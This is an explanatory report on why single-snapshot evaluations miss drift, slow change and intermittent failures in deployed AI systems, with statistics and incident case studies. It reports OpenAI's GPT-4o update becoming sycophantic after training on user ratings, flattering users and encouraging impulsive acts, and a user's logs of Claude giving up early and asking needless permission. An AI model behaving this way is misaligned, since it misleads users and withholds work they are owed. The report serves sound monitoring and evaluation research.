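# Single-snapshot evaluation of AI systems and the detection of drift, slow change and intermittent failures

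## What a single evaluation shows and what can change after it

Testers evaluate an AI system by sending it a set of inputs and having a grader (a person, a program or another model) decide which answers are acceptable. The result is usually one number, such as a failure rate of 2%. Many evaluations run once, or over a few days, and people then rely on the number for months. An evaluation used this way is a snapshot evaluation. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and counts the result as evidence for up to a year (Facchini, 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*).

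Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the model and everything else that shapes its answers, from hidden instructions to the servers it runs on. The operator keeps changing this system, and users change what they ask it. Some faults are also too rare or too specific to appear in one round of testing.

In the invented example used throughout, a company runs a customer-support assistant that answers 100,000 requests a day. Of those answers, 2% are wrong or useless, which makes 2,000 failures a day.

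### The result as an estimate

Write $p(x, c, t)$ for the probability that a system in configuration $c$ fails on input $x$ at time $t$. This is a probability even for one fixed input, because language models normally pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can succeed now and fail a minute later. A snapshot evaluation uses $n$ inputs, one configuration $c_0$ and one date $t_0$. With $y_i = 1$ for a failure and $0$ otherwise, the observed failure rate is

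$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i, c_0, t_0)$$

The company wants to know something else, namely the failure rate in live use at a later time $t$:

$$P(t) = \sum_{x,\,c} w_t(x, c)\, p(x, c, t)$$

Here $w_t(x, c)$ is the share of live requests that consist of input $x$ and reach configuration $c$. Treating $\hat{p}$ as $P(t)$ means extrapolating to other inputs, configurations and times.

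AI 800-3, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 summarises, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Even the wider population includes only questions that resemble the tested ones, so it excludes messages in which customers paste half an email thread unless the testers included similar messages.

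Facchini's own experiment compared model configurations and tested for change over time. Language models from five providers read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while only the founder's name and university varied. In September 2026 Facchini ran an older OpenAI model and its successor on the same day. Their overall patterns of bias differed (p < 0.001 in a joint test of nine effects), so an audit of the old model would have misdescribed its replacement. Facchini also ran the older model twice, a year apart, under the same dated identifier and with byte-identical prompts. Its overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005), and the extra money for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A further run five weeks later showed no detectable change.

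There is some evidence of a change over the year, but it is weak. No single effect remains significant under the strictest statistical correction, and the 2025 run did not record which model the server reported using. Of the other three models from 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the access route Facchini had used. Facchini calls the period during which an audit result remains accurate its *temporal validity*.

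If $c$ recorded every detail of a system, $t$ would matter only where the correct answer had changed. But an outside tester knows only a model name and a few settings, so $t$ also has to represent silent updates, which are changes that affect the system's behaviour but are not publicly disclosed.

### The layers of a deployed system

A request passes through several layers before it is answered, and a change in any of them can alter $p(x, c, t)$. Some of the changes in the table below come from Facchini. Others come from Zhang and Esposito (2026), who in *Reliability of AI Agents* reconstructed the change log of Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates by live video for the recruiting firm micro1. The examples without a source are invented and concern the support assistant.

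| Layer | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text from learned numerical weights | From 8 October 2026 Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Facchini) |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's text | The engineers behind Zara put a large prompt rewrite into service on 12 April 2026 (Zhang and Esposito) |
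| Filters | Block or alter inputs and outputs | A stricter privacy filter rejects refund requests that contain an order number |
| Retrieval | Finds documents and hands them to the model | A rebuilt search index omits the page on warranty terms |
| Tools | Let the model look things up or take actions | The order database switches to a new date format |
| Routing | Chooses the model or server for each request | Zara's update of 16 July 2026 added routing by region (Zhang and Esposito) |
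| Serving software and hardware | Run the model's calculations | The operator moves to chips that round numbers differently |

The model layer alone can change in several ways. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which saves memory and computation) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

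Many customers protect themselves with a pinned version, a model identifier that the provider says will always refer to the same model. Pinning helps. Zara's suppliers launched new models on three dates in the study period, and none of the launches affected the agent, which ran under fixed version names. But the other six layers can still change when the model is pinned, and Zhang and Esposito add that a vendor can update what it serves under a fixed name. They found that Zara's measured reliability changed materially even between the updates in its change log.

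### Patterns of change

Changes also differ in their course over time, which determines what kind of testing can find them.

An abrupt change happens at one moment and persists. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports 18 months of identical tests in which GPT models predicted an electronic property of materials. On 20 November 2024, a change at the endpoint (the address through which outside software accesses a provider's model) shifted the error by nearly half a unit within a day. Results from before that date no longer described the current system, but repeating the test once afterwards would have been enough to detect the change.

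Gradual change is harder to notice because each step is smaller than the noise in a test. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked the length of answers from 40 models that stayed in service for at least three months under names that should refer to one frozen model. Answer length held steady for only 8 of them. Answers from one dated GPT-4 snapshot got about 4% shorter each month for more than six months. A change in length does not necessarily mean a change in quality, and part of the trend may come from a change in what people asked, although the analysis adjusted for prompt length and whether the prompt was in English.

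The best evidence of periodic change comes from Tschisgale and Wulff's *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). They sent one physics problem to a fixed GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, for a total of 6,930 queries. The average score showed no long-term trend, but it had daily and weekly rhythms that accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series and swung the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They propose that the model was run in ways that use less compute when load was heavy, but they could not observe the servers. Because they tested only one problem on one model, the size of the effect may not carry over to other problems or models. Still, an evaluation always run at the same time each week could give a score that does not hold at other times.

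A single evaluation can miss an intermittent failure. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to consumer chatbots twice a day for 30 days. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date when its training data ended. On 18–21 and 23–24 September it gave August 2026, and its judgments shifted on exactly those days, so a test run only on the 22nd would have missed the change. A model's account of its own training is weak evidence by itself, but because the judgments shifted on the same days, a temporary change behind the interface is likely.

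A conditional failure occurs only when some condition holds, such as a long session, a particular date or a certain type of server. Repeating a test that never meets the condition will not find the failure, even if the failure is perfectly stable.

Whether a failure counts as intermittent or conditional depends on what the observer knows. If one server in a hundred is faulty, a customer sees a failure come and go at random, but an engineer who can read the server logs can test whether it depends on which server handled the request.

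Research on data streams uses similar terms differently. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls drift "gradual" when the new state becomes steadily more common alongside the old one, and "incremental" when the change passes through intermediate states. An operator who moves customers to a new model a few per cent at a time produces "gradual" drift in this sense. In the following chapters, drift covers both types and means any gradual change in how well a deployed system performs, whatever the cause.

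### Whether the system, the inputs or the right answers changed

Input drift, a change over time in what users send, can raise a system's live failure rate even if the system itself does not change. Suppose a support assistant fails on 1% of account questions and 6% of refund questions. If 80% of requests are account questions and 20% are refund questions, it fails on 2% of requests overall. If refund questions grow to 40% after a product recall, the overall rate rises to 3%, even though the assistant handles both types of question as it did before.

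Concept drift is a change in the correct answer to a given input. For example, if a company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 and its assistant keeps answering "30 days", that previously correct answer is now wrong.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes input drift, a change in $p(X)$, from concept drift proper, a change in $p(y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the input and $y$ is the correct output. The concept drift literature calls the first virtual drift and the second real drift. Detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, meaning inputs with known correct answers. Terms vary a good deal between authors, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" and "conditional shift" among the names for real drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as unforeseeable, which excludes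 predictable seasonal cycles. A support desk that is busy with returns every January should therefore include that pattern in its baseline.

These distinctions determine what a fixed test set (the same inputs run repeatedly) can reveal. Its score can change when the system changes, but not when real-world inputs drift, because the test inputs stay the same. Under concept drift, an improvement can even lower the score. If nobody updates the reference answers, an assistant that correctly learns the 14-day rule will appear to get worse.

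The causes are also not independent of each other. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users adapt to what a system gives them and find new uses for it after launch. A change in the system can therefore cause input drift. The grader can also change. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of Zara's interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, enough that a change of reviewer could be mistaken for a change in the agent.

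### Three faults and the statistics of finding them

The support assistant has three possible faults, each considered on its own against the same 2% baseline. The figures for fault (c) treat each session as one request.

| Fault | Requests affected per day | Overall failure rate | Extra failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Misrouting sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, where 10% fail | 800 | 2.064% | 64 |
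| (b) The failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage point a week | 100,000 | 2.1% after one week, 3% after ten | 100 after one week, 1,000 after ten |
| (c) Sessions resumed after an hour's pause, 3% of all sessions, fail 30% of the time | 3,000 | 2.84% | 840 |

Misrouting on this scale is not far-fetched; one of the Anthropic incidents in the next section was of this type.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests and finds 20 failures. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the test were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would include the true rate 95% of the time. Fault (a)'s overall rate of 2.064% is well within this range, and so is fault (b)'s rate after ten weeks. The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for an update next week or a type of session that the testers left out. If they open a new session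 for every test, fault (c) contributes nothing to the result, and even a test of a million requests would give a very narrow interval around a rate that omits it.

To use repeated tests as an alarm, the company needs a rule, such as investigating whenever 30 or more of 1,000 requests fail. A false alarm is a report of change when nothing has changed. If the true failure rate is still 2%, this rule produces a false alarm in about 2% of tests, or roughly one a year if the test runs weekly. Power is the probability that the test reports a change of a given size when that change has occurred. For a rise to 3%, the rule's power is about 53%. For fault (a) it is about 3%, barely more than the false-alarm rate, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of misrouting. A lower threshold would raise both the power and the number of false alarms. Improving one without worsening the other requires more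 data or better-chosen data.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm. If fault (b) sets off the alarm after ten weeks, customers will have received about 35,000 more failed answers than at the old rate.

The cause of a change in real results is seldom known. *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark that its developers run daily, recorded a slight fall in the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 26 to 27 July 2026, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had made changes to the model after release. The timing suggests that these changes may have caused the fall, but small test sets also produce slight falls by chance, and we cannot tell from the fall alone which explanation is correct.

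### The state of practice: NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), is the fullest account of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for federal experts (33 attendees), outside experts (26) and the NIST AI Consortium (157). The report lists more than 250 participants, although these figures add up to 216. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

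They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure.
- Human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output is of high quality.
- Security: whether it withstands attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and rules.
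- Large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

The slow rise in fault (b) belongs under functionality. Misrouting starts in the infrastructure and shows up in the answers, so a team that watches servers and a team that watches quality could both miss it. Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, and practitioners told them that logging across distributed infrastructure is fragmented, which makes such a fault even harder to trace.

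Rao and colleagues treat drift as an unsolved problem. They list "detecting performance degradation and drift" among the barriers to functionality monitoring, along with two others that help to explain it. Correct answers to live requests are often late, expensive or never available, and tracking performance over long periods takes extra logging and patience. Attendees also wanted baselines, and thresholds for how far a system could deviate from them before a review. The publication records these needs but proposes no method or number. Because it is a collection of what practitioners said, it cannot show how many organisations monitor for drift or how well they do it. One attendee remarked that third-party evaluations are often one-off events. Others asked how often to re-evaluate and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events. Rao and colleagues leave both questions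 open.

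## Three cases in which evaluations missed a degradation

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, have published accounts of three incidents in which a live system got worse and their evaluations failed to prevent it. Of the seven separate faults described, some affected a small share of requests or occurred only under a particular condition. Others affected most users, and a larger test sample would not have helped with those.

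### Anthropic, August to September 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic served Claude through its own API (the interface other software uses to call a model), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models ran on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic aimed to give users equally good answers whichever chip was used. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in this infrastructure that overlapped in late August.

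The first began on 5 August, when some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). Those servers gave worse answers to short requests, though Anthropic does not say how much worse. At first the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

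Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a message, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Bad answers therefore came in runs. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one misrouted message. Some of them had many, while most users had none, so users' accounts contradicted each other even though they were all accurate. Stickiness also makes a test weaker, because fifty questions asked in one conversation would mostly reach the same server and so be closer to one check of the routing than to fifty.

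The second fault came from a wrong setting that engineers deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

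The third fault was the hardest to reproduce. Before randomly picking each token, the servers sort the tokens by probability and keep only the most likely. On TPUs, the model is spread over many chips and sorting across all of them is slow, so Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make errors only among unlikely tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when they set the randomness to zero, and they deployed a workaround. They later found a cause. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so the token ranked first could differ between steps. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround.

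But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in the approximate method itself. For certain batch sizes, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the failure was intermittent. It also came and went when engineers switched debugging tools on or off. Anthropic confirmed the bug on the small model Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

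Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tracked performance metrics. Engineers also spot-checked the system by hand and released changes to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an agent can pass a coding task even if one of its steps went wrong. The evaluations were also noisy, and they did not run continuously on the production servers, which are the only place a load-balancing error can occur.

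Anthropic does not explain separately why the spot checks and the canary groups failed, but the mechanisms suggest reasons. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, an engineer who tries 30 separately routed prompts has a 79% chance of seeing no misrouted request. A canary group helps only if the fault occurs within it, and a small group may not produce the same batch sizes as full traffic. Misrouting grew twentyfold because of a change to load balancing, which staff regarded as standard and did not at first connect with the quality of answers.

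An outside tester's result would have depended on which platform they used to access the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either platform.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By the end of the month, the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

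The public learned of the faults in stages. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted an early notice of 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 and remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic acknowledged in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected for a month. The 16% figure appeared on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began.

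Anthropic fixed the routing and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the serving software. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

### Anthropic, March to April 2026

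Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces another decline to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so anyone who tested the same models through it would have missed the decline.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. A dialog box in the product explained the change to users. Anthropic's evaluations had detected at least part of the loss. They showed "slightly lower intelligence" with much less delay on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile. It has not published the results by type of task, and a small average loss could hide a large one on hard problems, where long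 reasoning helps most.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. Shortly before Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team still described medium effort on Hacker News as a "sweet spot" for most users. One person replied that they had not known about the new default until their results collapsed, and that they had lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

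The second change went live on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after a pause of more than an hour, engineers decided to clear the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. A bug made the program clear it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and it repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools. Sessions without a long pause were unaffected. Fault (c) of the support assistant has the same structure.

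The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Even after the complaints, two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those where staff were testing the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April. They later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

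The third change added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model's text between tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) to 25 words, and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the instruction went live on 16 April with the new model Opus 4.7. A user who noticed a difference that day could not tell whether the prompt or the model had caused it.

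During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say whether it is relative or in percentage points, how many evaluations the set contained, or how much the score varies between runs. In a large set, one score may fall by a few per cent by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the score fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

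Some users had their own measurements. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she found Claude had moved from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away. Her logs also recorded how often Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports no such cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards.

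bcherny, apparently replying to the same analysis, objected that Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning. Transcripts stored on a user's machine then lacked the reasoning even though the model had still done it, so an analyst could mistake the missing text for less thinking. He also mentioned a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to think. The April post-mortem does not list that change among the causes.

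Anthropic has since committed to having more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce answer quality will go out gradually, after a waiting period.

### OpenAI, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

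OpenAI wrote two posts about the incident. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The second and longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the review before launch:

- Offline evaluations, which run on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, "generally looked good".
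- In A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, users seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style.
- No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

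OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the favourable numbers and launched.

In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the new model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also added a reward based on such ratings in training, so the model had learned to give the kind of answer that people rated well. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to flatter could be expected to do well on the A/B test, and testing with more users would only have made the good result more certain.

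*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, supports this account. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests were also more likely to return daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, and set up an internal channel to discuss it.

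Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the late-March version, which OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic, and that the company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's posts leave this out. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. In March, he and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The April fault therefore lasted about four days only if the March version counts as acceptable. A test that compared HH with its predecessor would have understated the problem, because the predecessor was also sycophantic.

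OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

### User reports as the route of discovery

In all three incidents, user complaints prompted or helped to drive the investigation. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how common this is. It covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers or engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors raised the rest. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

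What the monitors count is part of the explanation. One monitor that Chen and colleagues reproduce raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, and it counts a misrouted or flattering answer as a successful call. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that gateways, the programs that switch a company's traffic between model providers, also log a poor answer as a success. Chen and colleagues found that users often identified the incidents in which a service returned bad content without any error.

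User reports can be false alarms, and users can be right that something is wrong but misjudge what it is. In the autumn of 2025, growing numbers of people complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse, although neither staff use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a small team spent a week working only on these complaints and found no single large fault that explained a steady decline.

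The investigation did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also lost accuracy each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions relied on such summaries, so average accuracy across users could fall even if the software stayed the same. The team traced individual complaints to the exact hardware involved because it had just improved the feedback command for that purpose.

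### The seven faults compared

Dates run from the start of each fault to the fix or reversal.

| Fault | Share affected | Duration | Triggering condition | Route of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting (Anthropic, 2025) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September; full rollout of the fix by 18 September | Request reaches a server meant for long inputs | User reports, then investigation |
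| Corrupted output (Anthropic, 2025) | No figure published | 25 August to 2 September | Request runs on Anthropic's TPU servers | Investigation that followed user reports |
| Compiler fault (Anthropic, 2025) | No figure published | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Certain batch sizes and model configurations | Investigation; user reports for Opus 3 |
| Lower reasoning effort (Anthropic, 2026) | Most users kept the new default | 4 March to 7 April | Default setting left unchanged | Small loss measured before launch; user reports led to the reversal |
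| Caching fault (Anthropic, 2026) | No figure published | 26 March to 10 April | Session resumed after more than an hour | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| System-prompt line (Anthropic, 2026) | No figure published | 16 to 20 April | None reported beyond use of the affected products | Broader evaluations during the investigation |
| Sycophantic update (OpenAI, 2025) | ChatGPT's default model; no figure published | 24 to 28 April, plus about a day for the rollback | None | User feedback and usage data; expert testers had voiced unease before launch |

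Nearly everything in the table comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. Only the misrouting has a figure for the share affected. Neither company has released the scores of the evaluations that looked fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure to detect the problems came from having too few questions and how much from having the wrong ones. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the post. For the OpenAI incident, reporters with inside sources found a relevant omission, but there is no comparable outside investigation of the two Anthropic incidents. InfoQ notes that, in the second of these, one user claimed the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

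The three incidents also cannot show how often evaluations fail, or how good users are at finding faults, because public post-mortems rarely cover faults that tests catch before release and never cover faults that nobody notices. Unnoticed faults are probably most common where no person reads each answer. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in a live session but may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

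## How many tests a rare or intermittent failure needs

Suppose each request fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. All of $n$ requests succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Butler and Finelli derive this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for programs that control aircraft and industrial plants. They warn that it assumes a constant $p$. If the failure rate changes over time, a tester has to estimate it separately for each period, which takes more tests.

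For a 95% chance of at least one failure, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With misrouting at 0.8% of requests, this is $-2.996 / -0.00803$, or 373 tests. That is enough only if the tester can recognise every misrouted request from its answer, for example by a Thai word in an English answer. In fault (a) of the support assistant, only 10% of misrouted requests fail, so misrouting produces a failed answer in 0.08% of requests. The tester then needs about 3,740 tests for a 95% chance of getting at least one such answer, and those tests would also produce about 75 ordinary failures that look the same.

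The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every test succeeds. After $n$ tests without a failure, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For large $n$, this is close to $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 clean tests bound the failure rate at about 1%, because if the true rate were higher, all 300 tests would succeed less than 5% of the time. The bound applies only to the kinds of request that were tested.

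Safety testers often have too few prompts to detect failures at the rates that concern them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest suite in the review has 2,100.

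Even 100,000 tests without a failure are too few to demonstrate "five nines" reliability, which is 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a majority vote over eight answers, made no errors on five question templates within a budget of 100,000 evaluations. By the rule of three, 100,000 independent tests without a failure put an upper bound of three in 100,000 on the failure rate, so demonstrating five nines would take about 300,000.

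### Dilution

When a fault has no distinctive symptom, the tester has to find it as a rise in the overall failure rate. Fault (a) raises that rate very little:

$$0.992 \times 2\% + 0.008 \times 10\% = 2.064\%$$

To compare a failure rate $p_1$ before a change with a rate $p_2$ after it, the usual approximation for the number of requests on each side is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

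The value $z_{0.975} = 1.960$ sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and $z_{0.80} = 0.842$ sets the power at 80%. For fault (a):

- $(1.960+0.842)^2 = 7.85$
- $0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.02064 \times 0.97936 = 0.03981$
- $(0.02064-0.02)^2 = 4.096 \times 10^{-7}$
- $n = 7.85 \times 0.03981 / (4.096 \times 10^{-7}) \approx 763{,}000$

The company would have to grade about 763,000 answers from before the fault and the same number from after it. At 100,000 requests a day, each set is nearly eight days of its entire traffic. If the company already knew the exact rate before the fault, it would need about 379,000 answers, all from after the fault, by the one-sample formula in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026).

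The table compares the two tasks for different shares of misrouted requests. The last column counts requests on each side of the comparison.

| Share misrouted | Overall failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server | Requests to detect the rise in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.064% | 373 | 763,000 |
| 2% | 2.16% | 149 | 125,000 |
| 4% | 2.32% | 74 | 32,000 |
| 16% | 3.28% | 18 | 2,500 |

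The number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the rise, so halving the share of affected requests roughly quadruples it. Anthropic's misrouting would therefore have been much easier to detect at its peak of 16% than in its first weeks, assuming the wrong servers did as much damage as in the example.

The company needs far fewer requests if the logs record which server handled each one. It can then compare a 10% failure rate on the wrong servers with 2% on the right ones, which by the same formula takes only about 135 requests in each group (a rough figure, since the approximation is poor for groups this small). Collecting 135 misrouted requests by chance takes about 17,000 requests in all, which is still a big test but much smaller than one of 763,000.

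### Tests that share a server

All these numbers assume independent tests. Suppose the company's test program opens 20 connections and sends 50 questions over each. If routing is "sticky", as it was at Anthropic, and each connection stays on one server, the program has only 20 chances to reach a wrong server. It misses a 0.8% routing fault with probability $0.992^{20}$, which is 85%. If the router assigned each of the 1,000 questions separately, the chance of missing the fault would be 0.03%.

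In the other 15% of cases, at least 50 of the 1,000 questions go to a wrong server. The company would then estimate from the test that misrouting affects at least 5% of requests, over six times the true share.

Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise estimate. For $n$ tests in groups of $m$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

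where $\rho$ is the correlation between two tests in the same group. On a sticky connection, two questions always reach the same server, so for the share of misrouted requests $\rho = 1$ and the 1,000 tests count as 20. For the overall failure rate the loss is much smaller. Most failures have nothing to do with the server, $\rho$ is only about 0.0025, and the same 1,000 tests count as about 890. A tester can therefore have a perfectly good estimate of the average failure rate from a test that is nearly useless for finding the routing fault.

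Testers can easily avoid this by opening a new connection for every question. Other sources of dependence are less obvious. If the operator stores answers and reuses them for identical prompts, a hundred repeats of one prompt amount to one test. Questions from the same template also tend to fail together.

### Repeating a prompt or adding a new one

A tester with a fixed budget can run a few prompts many times or many prompts once. If $T$ prompts run $k$ times each, the variance of the average score is

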